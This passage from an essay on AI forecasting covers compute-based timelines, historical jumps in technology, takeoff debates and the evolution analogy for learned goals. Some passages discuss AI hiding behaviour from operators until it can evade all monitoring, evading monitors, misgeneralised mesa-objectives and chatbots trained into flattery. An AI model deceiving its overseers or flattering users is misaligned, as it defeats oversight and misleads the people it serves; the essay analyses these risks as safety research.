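All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. To turn them into dates, Cotra projected three trends, which Epoch AI set out in a summary of her report:

- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years.
- The price of compute halves every two and a half years, until it has fallen about a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

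For each year, the model calculates how much of the range of compute requirements a developer could afford to meet. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI by very early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and underestimated the chance by later dates, because researchers would have time to find a cheaper route than scaling up the methods of 2020.

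### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the whole approach. He begins with Moravec's 1988 prediction that supercomputers would reach the brain's 10^13 operations a second by about 2010 and that strong AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive. Later forecasters decided that Moravec had chosen the wrong biological quantity and replaced it with another. Yudkowsky thinks the mistake was to compare brains and machines by the resources they use.

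He compares computation to energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently. Most neurons fire at most 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, while a chip can perform a billion steps in sequence each second. A fast sequential machine can imitate many slow parts working in parallel, but the reverse is not true, so some tasks that take a brain a lot of computation may take a machine little.

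On this view, the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much compute is needed at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. Yudkowsky still expects that estimates of the compute needed will tend to be too high if they are based on today's methods, because researchers rarely forget a good method and the amount needed falls as they find better ones.

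In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered that most of this criticism targets assumptions Cotra did not make about how transformative AI will be developed. Training one giant model is an unusually crude approach, so Epoch AI suggests treating the resulting date as a soft upper bound. Karnofsky similarly writes on his blog, Cold Takes, that even some of Cotra's most demanding anchors will probably become affordable this century if AI keeps growing at the rates she estimated.

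Yudkowsky's energy analogy is strongest against the claim that equal compute produces equal intelligence, and GPT-4's 35 lifetimes of computation support him on this point. The analogy is weaker against using compute to measure progress. The scaling laws have held without relying on biology, but we cannot tell from them how good a network's predictions must be before it can do a manager's job. Cotra used the brain to fill that gap, and Yudkowsky's objection weakens this part of her method most.

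Yudkowsky also distrusted her figure for algorithmic progress. If better algorithms halve the compute needed only every two to three years, then the methods of 2006 should have matched AlphaGo, which appeared a decade later, when given 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo used. He found this absurd because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to train networks with more than a few layers.

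### The input that was wrong

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) reviews the forecast's record. Alexander credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come mainly from more compute, that it would be smooth enough to measure, and that companies would build huge data centres. But he no longer finds her central date plausible. He says most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming from people who expect the present approach to fail.

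Algorithmic progress was the least accurate input. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make compute about 30% more productive each year, but the actual increase was about 200%, a tripling. Alexander takes these numbers from John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data in 2025. Developers also obtained somewhat more physical compute than expected. Together, these trends multiplied effective compute (physical compute adjusted for better algorithms) by 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6.

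Cotra had relied mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. The requirement halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. Cotra then assumed slower progress, because nobody can directly reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. The study's rate was therefore too slow a proxy, and her adjustment made the error larger. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

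A simplified calculation shows how much it mattered. The largest training run of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor needs 3 × 10^34, or 300 billion times as much. Closing that gap takes 21 years (until 2041) at 3.6-fold annual growth and 11 years at 10.7-fold growth. Correcting only the physical compute would have shortened the wait to 17 years, and correcting only the algorithms to 12. Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she gave weight to higher anchors and expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

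Errors in the biological estimates matter less. If the brain is ten times faster than Carlsmith estimated, the neural-network anchors rise about a hundredfold, since a larger model also needs more training data. At the actual growth rate, that delays the forecast date by about two years. The highest and lowest anchors also roughly cancel out. Alexander reports that discarding every anchor except a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

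The forecast was also too confident. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now typical. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that she had entered algorithmic progress and the rate at which prices fall as single numbers instead of ranges. If she had let algorithmic gains vary between 30% and 200% a year, the simplified calculation would have given dates from 2032 to 2041 for a single anchor, and it would have been obvious which input deserved more research.

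In 2023, Tom Davidson published an extended version of Cotra's model that allowed for AI speeding up AI research, and its median was 2043. Crox replaced the model's inputs with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030, which Alexander remarks matches current expectations. This agreement is only weak evidence for 2030, because many people who hold those expectations know the model and have watched the same trends. Alexander's review can show that the growth rates were wrong, but nobody can check the compute requirement until a transformative model exists.

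The lifetime anchor, the lowest of the anchors, already looks too low as a median, even after adjustment. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, it passed 10^28 FLOP in about 2025, but no transformative model followed. Cotra's distribution for this anchor did, however, extend far higher.

The same model can produce late dates. At this growth rate, effective compute would reach about 2 × 10^33 FLOP by 2030, and Sevilla's team expected power and chips to be sufficient until then. If the requirement is 10^38 FLOP, as in the long-horizon anchor, and growth slows to one doubling a year after 2030, the date is 2046.

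It is unclear whether long tasks need a long horizon in training. MTAIR argues that a model that can write a 10-page book probably has most of the skills needed for a 1,000-page one, so training for the longer book may not take 100 times as much compute. By early 2026, AI systems could handle some tasks that take people several hours, though much of their training had consisted of predicting the next word. This suggests that skills learned over short horizons carry over fairly well to longer tasks, which favours the lower anchors.

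### Counting years of effort

The other method starts from a reference class of ambitious technical projects and calculates how often they succeed per year of serious effort. It needs no theory of intelligence. Davidson developed it in his *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021), and MTAIR uses a simpler version.

MTAIR's example has three projects. Nuclear energy took about 8 years and the internet about 30, while the search for a cure for cancer has gone on for about 50 years without success. That makes two successes in 88 project-years, a success rate of about 2.3% a year. At that rate, a new project would take about 44 years on average.

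HLMI, however, is not a new project. Researchers have pursued it since 1956, and each year of failure is evidence that it is harder than the average project. MTAIR therefore sets the chance of success in a given year at

P = 1 / (Y + m)

where Y is the number of years of fruitless effort so far. The constant m is chosen so that a new project has a 50% chance of succeeding within the expected time, which here makes m equal to 44. By 2027 there will have been 71 fruitless years, so the chance for that year is 1/(71 + 44), or about 0.9%. To find the chance for the decade from 2027 to 2036, one multiplies together the chances of failure in each of its ten years. The product is 114/124, or 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of success.

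Cancer is a questionable member of the class, since it is many diseases and a cure is a different kind of goal from a machine. Excluding it leaves two successes in 38 years, or 5.3% a year, and m falls to 19. The yearly success rate more than doubles, but the chance for the decade rises only to 10%, because the 71 years of failure make up most of the denominator, which falls only from 115 to 90. Even a reference class in which projects typically succeed within a year would give about 12%.

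The starting date matters more. If serious work on HLMI began in 2012, when AlexNet showed what deep learning could do, there will have been only 15 years without success by 2027. The chance for the decade is then 15% with cancer in the class and 23% without it. But anyone who chooses 2012 should, for consistency, also leave out the years when only a few people were working on the other projects.

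The formula doesn't account for visible progress because its only information about AI is that HLMI does not exist yet. A year in which AI systems go from failing a hard mathematics test to passing it counts the same as a year in which funding collapses and nothing happens. The method is designed to supply a starting point before anyone looks at such details, so 8% is a poor final estimate for someone who already knows them.

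MTAIR offers a partial remedy for people who think hardware drives progress, which is to count doublings of compute instead of years. Suppose there have been 71 doublings so far and m is still 44. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the next decade will contain about 18 doublings, and counting these instead of the 10 years raises the chance of success from 8% to 14%. The formula still does not account for anything the extra compute achieves.

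### Economic revolutions as a base rate

MTAIR applies the same method to changes as large as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. It counts doublings of the world economy instead of years, which would be misleading because history has sped up so much. It estimates between 2 and 10 doublings from the first humans to the Agricultural Revolution, takes 6 as the average, and adds 8 more up to the Industrial Revolution. Two revolutions in 14 doublings is a rate of about 14% per doubling.

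At 3% annual growth, an economy doubles in about 23.4 years. MTAIR gives the resulting base rate as 0.7% a year, but 14.3% divided by 23.4 is 0.61%. The 0.7% may come from treating 14.3% as a cumulative probability, which implies a yearly chance of 0.66%. The previous example averaged its projects by simple division, so 0.6% is more consistent with it.

The difference hardly affects the forecast. MTAIR counts Y from about 1840, the end of the Industrial Revolution, so Y will be 187 in 2027. With the printed rate, m is 143 and the chance for 2027 to 2036 is 2.9%. With the corrected rate, m is 164 and the chance is 2.8%. Using 2 or 10 early doublings instead of 6 changes it only to 3.2% or 2.5%. The estimates vary little because they all depend mainly on the long wait since 1840, but two events are far too few to establish a reliable rate.

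### Forecasts in 2026

The current forecasts that Alexander describes, from the late 2020s to the 2040s, are far earlier than the base rates suggest. A median of 2030, the date from Crox's version of the model, means about a 50% chance of AGI by then, while the base rate from ambitious projects gives only 3% for 2027 to 2030. A median of 2045 means the same chance by that year, but the base rate up to then is 14% and does not reach 50% until 2140.

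Forecasts probably differ partly because they use different definitions. Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, has had separate questions for years about "weakly general" AI and the first general AI system, and the same person may expect one several years before the other.

A low base rate is compatible with an early forecast if recent evidence is strong enough. Suppose someone starts with the 8% chance for 2027 to 2036, or odds of 8 to 92. If they think the progress of the past few years was ten times as likely in a world where HLMI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 80 to 92, a probability of 47%. A factor of three instead gives 21%. Much of the disagreement about dates is about the size of this factor, which depends in part on the earlier question of whether current methods are enough.

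None of this justifies much confidence in a particular year, but Alexander warns against treating uncertainty as a reason to expect a late date. Cotra's main error was predicting too late a date, and anyone who dismissed her forecast as uncertain would have been less prepared than someone who took it seriously.

### Whether an earlier date raises the risk

An earlier date usually increases the chance of alignment failure because it leaves less time for research. Suppose researchers have a 4% chance each year of finding a reliable way to align HLMI, and that without one the chance of alignment failure is 50%. If HLMI arrives after 4 years, there is a 15% chance they have found one, and the chance of failure is 42%. If it arrives after 24 years, there is a 62% chance they have found one, and the chance of failure falls to 19%.

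This assumes that every year of research is equally useful. If researchers can make progress only by studying systems very similar to HLMI, and such systems exist only in the last 4 years before it arrives, the chance of failure is 42% whichever date is right. The truth probably lies between these cases. Researchers learned a lot about reward hacking from the agents of 2026 that they could not have learned from the systems of 2016, but they can also prepare monitoring and security before the most capable systems exist.

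A later date could even be worse if high-level machine intelligence arrives by a different path, since research on language models may be of little use for a brain-like system.

The reason for a delay therefore matters as much as its length. If scarce chips and electricity delay HLMI until 2045, researchers will probably spend many of those years working with systems that increasingly resemble it. If it has to wait for a missing idea, they might have only months to study the result.

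## Do technologies advance in jumps?

The time developers have to study the first HLMI depends partly on whether AI ability rises steadily or jumps. A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both plan for gradual progress. After a jump, they would be relying on safety methods that nobody had tried on a similar system, and they would have less time to notice a fault.

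AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, argues that a jump would also make it easier for one company or state to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and could make safety depend on a single release. If a jump is likely, research that looks for warning signs is more useful than research that calculates when present trends will reach human level.

Some of the history of technological change can be measured, but people often answer this question from a general view of how technology develops. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about the future of AI are mostly disagreements about the history and future of technological change, not about the technologies themselves.

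### A search for jumps in the past

In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), Katja Grace and colleagues collected inventions that looked like sudden advances. They drew on their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. Discover reported that they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. For each invention, they chose a measure, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and looked for historical data on it.

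They then calculated how many years ahead of the trend each new record came. In their example, a quantity stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new figure plainly broke from it.

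In 38 trends, they found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Only 14 of these were both large and robust, and ten events produced all 14. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists the events:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- its replacement eight years later
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
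- the Paris Gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at unusually high temperatures.

The size of a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with an exponential trend in the size of British warships, it came about 400 years early. But the warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if that acceleration was the real trend, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early.

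### The atomic bomb and penicillin

Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first atomic bombs, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. Explosive power had doubled twice in a millennium, and it then rose by the equivalent of eleven more doublings at once. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

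Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, suggests that nuclear weapons were a jump because nature has no energy source between chemical and nuclear energy that engineers could have used as an intermediate step. Nuclear energy is typically about 100,000 times as concentrated as chemical energy.

The bombs brought a jump in how much destruction one aircraft could deliver, but they were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same explosive power. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, while making one more atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project raises the figure for the bombs to about $111,000 per ton. These estimates are rough, and the price of TNT leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb.

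Penicillin is also seen as revolutionary, but AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no jump equal to even ten years of earlier progress. The sharpest fall in deaths from syphilis was worth five years of progress and came around 1940, before American companies could make enough penicillin to treat ten patients. They began to mass-produce it between 1942 and 1944. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, and the largest change in a single year was worth only four years of earlier progress, though there were just three earlier years for comparison.

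Penicillin was still a great improvement in treating syphilis. The older treatment with arsenic and bismuth reportedly cured over 90% of those who completed it, but it took a year and was toxic, so perhaps only a quarter completed it. Penicillin took about eight days. If nearly everyone completed it and 85% were cured, the overall cure rate rose from about 23% to 85%. This doesn't seem to count as a jump, because jumps are measured in years of earlier progress and treatment had already been improving quickly. Salvarsan, an arsenic drug, had been just as dramatic an improvement over mercury in 1910.

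### Selection bias and fast-moving fields

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large, robust jump. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the researchers treat the figure as a loose upper bound for similar technologies, not a base rate. The bound is loose because they studied some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps at other times. The jumps also overlap, since four of the ten events behind them set records for crossing the Atlantic. Averaged over the trends, a large, robust jump occurred in about one year in a thousand, which would give a new trend a 1% chance per decade.

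The study included two trends in AI. The ratings of chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without a ten-year jump. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier image-recognition systems, though the comparison uses just two years of earlier results.

Years of progress are also an awkward unit for measuring jumps in AI. If an ability doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is 17 doublings, or an increase of more than 100,000 times. A sudden thirtyfold increase would equal less than three years of progress, too little for the study to count, but it could easily cause a safety method to fail.

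Several of the ten events also owed as much to someone's willingness to pay as to a discovery. The steamship Great Eastern never filled its holds, and Germany apparently built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians. A government could pay for an AI training run a hundred times larger than any before it. The largest runs are growing fourfold a year, so this one would be only about three years ahead of the trend, but developers would have had no chance to test their methods on runs of intermediate size.

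### Whether a worse version comes first

Yudkowsky thinks AI could cross a threshold suddenly, and in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he compares this to the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one split atom that split another. While k is below 1, each chain dies out after 1/(1 − k) splits on average, which is 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the reaction can sustain itself. Fermi calculated that this would happen between the pile's 56th and 57th layers, and it did on December 2, 1942.

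Layer 57 of Fermi's reactor was much like layer 56, but adding it made the chain reaction self-sustaining. Yudkowsky thinks self-improving AI may have a similar threshold, where each improvement leads to at least one more of the same size. The mechanism is clear, but Fermi could calculate k, the neutron multiplication factor, from measurements, and nobody can yet calculate an equivalent for AI. The reactor is also poor evidence that crossing a threshold makes power jump suddenly. It produced only about half a watt at first, and AI Impacts attributes the later jump in explosive power to the energy gap between nuclear and chemical reactions rather than to the chain reaction.

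Hanson objects that tools have always helped people make better tools, and that this has rarely let one group get far ahead. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of their blog posts, he imagines a company that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be used this way. In 1968, Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubts that even seeing modern software would have saved the team, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting similarly gradual progress in AI, with each invention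 providing a starting point for others.

Yudkowsky answers that the key factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's software helped his staff but did not make them more intelligent, whereas AI systems that design better AI systems improve the researchers themselves. This is a good reason to expect AI to speed up more than Engelbart's team did, but the many small insights might still be needed.

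Christiano also expects fast change, but not a jump. He argues that before anyone builds an extremely capable system, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already transforming the world. In a 2018 essay, he turned this into a prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Growth would therefore reach about 19% a year before it reached 100%. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI system kills everyone.

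In his reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that a system with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. He noted that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He sees human origins the same way, since chimpanzees share most of our brain's design but have not built spaceships that get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

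The first non-stop transatlantic flight supports both views. According to Grace, the Wright Flyer's top speed in 1903 was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If the Flyer could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of ships. But aeroplanes lacked the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as ships. Worse aeroplanes came first, as Christiano would expect, but the record for crossing the ocean still jumped by more than 300 years' worth of progress.

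The jump occurred because speed was useless for this purpose until range passed a threshold. AI may have similar thresholds, since a system that can do 90% of a manager's job may be of little use if nobody can tell which 10% it will get wrong.

The best support for Christiano's view is the distribution of jumps in the AI Impacts study. Trends in a single product feature, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The six trends that roughly measured how well a product served its purpose had two jumps in total, neither large. Jumps may be rarer in whatever people work hardest to improve, though six trends are too few to be sure. AI developers work hard to make their systems useful, so usefulness may rise smoothly even if other properties do not.

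One such property is the ability to deceive. Yudkowsky points out that an AI system that expects to hide only 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it misbehaving. It loses that reason once it is certain it can hide everything. A small, smooth gain in ability could therefore cause an abrupt change in behaviour, after every earlier version had behaved well in tests.

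### Two separate kinds of sudden change

The MTAIR team's *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* divides this dispute into two questions. The first is whether ability will jump around the time of the first HLMI because of how developers reach it. The second is whether a feedback loop, in which HLMI speeds up the research that produces better HLMI, will later cause an intelligence explosion. The table shows the team's understanding of the main positions.

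| Question | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will ability jump around HLMI? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Will there be an intelligence explosion? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| How will the economy grow afterwards? | Ever faster, without significant doublings on the way | Ever faster, with full doublings of about a year on the way | Doubling every few weeks or months | Doubling every few years or more slowly |
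| Will many systems share the ability? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether there is a jump depends on what developers still lack just before HLMI. If it is compute, ability will jump only if a system with slightly less compute is much less capable. If it is software, the number of remaining breakthroughs matters. The team assumes that these are about equal in size, so if four remain, the last would cover a quarter of the remaining distance to HLMI, and if a hundred remain, only 1%. Ability could also jump if the last piece makes all the others work, as in whole brain emulation, where a model that is 99% complete may do almost nothing useful. Spare hardware would make a jump larger, because developers could immediately run the new system faster or in many copies, but it would not cause a jump by itself.

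The mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop earlier, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the repeated process recursive self-improvement. According to MTAIR, this process is likely to become explosive if three conditions hold: improvements do not rapidly become harder to find, there is no ceiling just above human level, and progress depends mainly on intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up.

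Chollet disputes the last condition in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that what a mind can achieve depends heavily on its surroundings, tools and culture, and that if one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks. Science already uses its own results to do more science, but Chollet thinks its progress has been roughly linear despite exponential growth in the effort people put into it.

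His argument is strongest where research has to wait for something. If 60% of the time in AI research was spent thinking and 40% waiting for experiments, thinking a thousand times faster would make the research only 2.5 times as fast. But the waiting time is not fixed, because better researchers may learn more from each experiment and design faster chips. The scientists in his example also had much the same brains throughout, so we can't tell from their record what happens when the researchers themselves improve. The MTAIR team considers this condition an important crux that its model treats too simply.

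The other proposed brake, an upper limit to intelligence, is weaker. There is little reason to think such a limit lies just above human level, and a limit on each system would not restrict how many systems people could run. HLMI that designed cheaper chips would enable more copies of itself, which could design still cheaper chips. Both brakes act on the feedback loop, so neither would prevent a jump before HLMI.

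### AI's record to 2026

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests on one scale, so it remains usable after individual tests become too easy. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) report that the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. After April 2024, the best score rose by about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before.

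This was a change of speed rather than a jump. At the earlier rate of about 8 points a year, the best score would have reached about 153 by September 2026. Astra scored about 14 points above that, which is less than two years of progress at the earlier rate, and that lead had built up over many models.

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's figures for the period since 2024 imply a doubling every 89 days, but METR later found an error that had raised recent values by up to a quarter. The UK AI Security Institute and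 Anthropic have since estimated a doubling time of about four months.

Doubling every seven months, GPT-4's 3.5 minutes would have grown to just under two hours by February 2026. Twelve hours was about 19 months ahead of that trend. The two measures therefore agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because both rely heavily on tasks with answers that are easy to check.

Neither measure is good at detecting the jumps that matter most. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in a March 2026 evaluation. A stronger model could be far ahead, and METR couldn't tell how far. A horizon at 50% success also gives little idea of how long a system could work unsupervised. Epoch's index averages many tests, so it can rise steadily while a single ability jumps, as scores on ARC-AGI-3 did in 2026. If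 the dangerous ability is narrow, such as evading monitors, the average could easily hide a jump in it.

### AI systems in AI research

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Whether this is alarming depends on how the term is defined. Forethought uses it even where people still do almost all the work, and by that definition Amodei is clearly right. An intelligence explosion would also require each gain to make the next one come sooner.

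Anthropic's figures measure how much work has moved to Claude, but not how much faster the research goes. Anthropic's models rated Claude as leading 26% of the research in August. If Claude did that share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. Claude's share of the code is even harder to convert into research speed.

Outside evidence is less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam finds no upward trend in OpenAI's results on real research tasks.

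Epoch's index doesn't show a clear effect either. While Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding, the best score kept rising by about 14 to 16 points a year. Perhaps Claude's help was small, or only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. It may also be too early to see the effect, since Claude led hardly any of the research until after February 2026 and new models take months to build.

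The most explicit recent forecast is in a September 2026 paper on recursive self-improvement by more than 20 researchers, led by Cunningham. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026) reports that some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. Extending METR's trend leads to a similar date. If the time horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours in March 2026, it would reach about 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work, by mid-2028. But this assumes that the trend holds for almost seven more doublings, beyond the range METR can now measure, and that success on test tasks carries over to open-ended research.

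### Smooth progress and the next stage

The smooth progress so far is evidence against a jump on the path developers are now following. If scaled-up deep learning leads to HLMI, the last step will probably resemble earlier ones, and developers will have systems almost as capable to study first. The trend is much weaker evidence about other paths. Atlantic liners became steadily faster for about 80 years, but that record would not have helped a shipowner predict aeroplanes. If Byrnes is right that a brain-like algorithm is still missing, the smooth progress of language models cannot be used to predict how suddenly that algorithm would arrive.

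A smooth trend is also poor evidence against a feedback loop, because a loop can begin smoothly. Suppose ability doubles in 12 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The third doubling ends after about 33 months instead of 36, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. But if the pattern continued, the time per doubling would shrink to zero by month 120, so some physical limit would have to stop it before then.

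The estimated risk depends on whether ability jumps and whether a feedback loop follows HLMI. Suppose alignment has a 50% chance of failing if ability jumps and a 20% chance if it does not. Lowering the chance of a jump from 32%, the upper bound from past technologies, to 10% would then reduce the overall risk from 30% to 23%. But the 20% figure is based on the assumption that smooth progress gives developers time to correct faults. If a feedback loop after HLMI removed that time and raised the chance of failure without a jump to 40%, the overall risk would be 41%, even with only a 10% chance of a jump.

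Some jumps can be predicted by tracking the right quantity. According to Grace, a ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, many times faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that the speed record for delivering a weapon across the ocean would jump once rockets had the range. For AI, the quantities to track might be how often a model detects that it is being tested, how much it can hide from a monitor, and how long it can do research without human help.

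## Does human evolution predict what trained machines will want?

Whether powerful machines arrive suddenly or gradually, they cause an alignment failure only if they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The best-known argument that they will do so comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that increased inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how many copies of a person's genes reach later generations, including copies carried by relatives. The people it produced want food, friendship, sex and status rather than genetic fitness itself, and many use contraception. By analogy, a machine trained for one aim might pursue another.

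The essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution is not a person and has no goals. More careful wording avoids this objection: a process that kept whatever scored well on a measure produced minds that do not try to raise their score. People who disagree about AI mostly accept that this happened once, but they disagree about whether training a neural network is the same kind of process.

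### How a trained system could acquire its own aims

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) made the argument precise. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or designs for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser because it searches for connection strengths that score well, and so is a chess program that looks ahead. A bottle cap keeps water in well but is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

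If training produces a network that does its own searching, there are two optimisers with two objectives. The paper calls training the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". Programmers write the base objective, such as a reward for winning, but not the mesa-objective, which is whatever the network was searching for when it happened to score well.

Hubinger and colleagues expect training to produce planners mainly in varied environments, and they explain why with a simple model. Training has a fixed amount of design effort, P, to prepare a network for N different situations. If all of it goes into ready-made rules, each situation gets P/N. If f(x) goes into a planner that contributes x in every situation, each gets (P − f(x))/N + x. Suppose P is 1,000, and a planner that contributes 10 takes 100 to build. With 5 situations, each gets 200 from rules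 alone and 190 with the planner, so training favours rules alone. With 100 situations, each gets 10 from rules alone and 19 with the planner, so training favours the planner. On this account, plants get by on simple rules, while animals with brains can work out how to respond to new situations.

A planner can have the wrong objective without anyone noticing. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to reach the door of a maze, and all the doors in training are red, so aiming for red things earns the same reward as aiming for doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects.

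Training may even favour such substitutes because they save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain gives the child an immediate reason to avoid stubbing its toe, without that calculation. Hubinger and colleagues used evolution mainly to illustrate these ideas. In a footnote, they called the comparison "an evocative analogy" and said they did not expect it to withstand intense scrutiny.

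### Squirrels, sugar and flattery

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely more heavily on the analogy with evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they use it to argue against the intuition that developers who keep selecting friendly AI systems will end up with friendly ones.

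*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the book, begins with squirrels, which hoard nuts because they have an urge to. Hoarding as part of a plan to reproduce would require understanding winter, hunger and mating. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before they had brains that could do this, so the urge evolved first. Similarly, sweetness was a good guide to nutrition for humans until they invented sweeter and less healthy food. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small difference between what people pursued and what training favoured became a big one when technology improved.

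Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers resemble natural selection because they reinforce behaviour without knowing what produces it. Their example is a chatbot that flatters its users. Training rewarded answers that people approved of, and the resulting data cannot show whether a system helps people or pleases them. The urge to flatter that this training produces can seriously harm a user at risk of psychosis.

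One objection is that many people do want children. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible, and that sperm banks have to pay their donors. They also imagine a treatment that protects a child from all illness by replacing its DNA with different molecules. If it were safe and cheap, they expect nearly all parents would eventually accept it, which suggests that parents want children rather than copies of their genes. An AI system that cared about kindness in this way might find a substitute that people would consider worthless.

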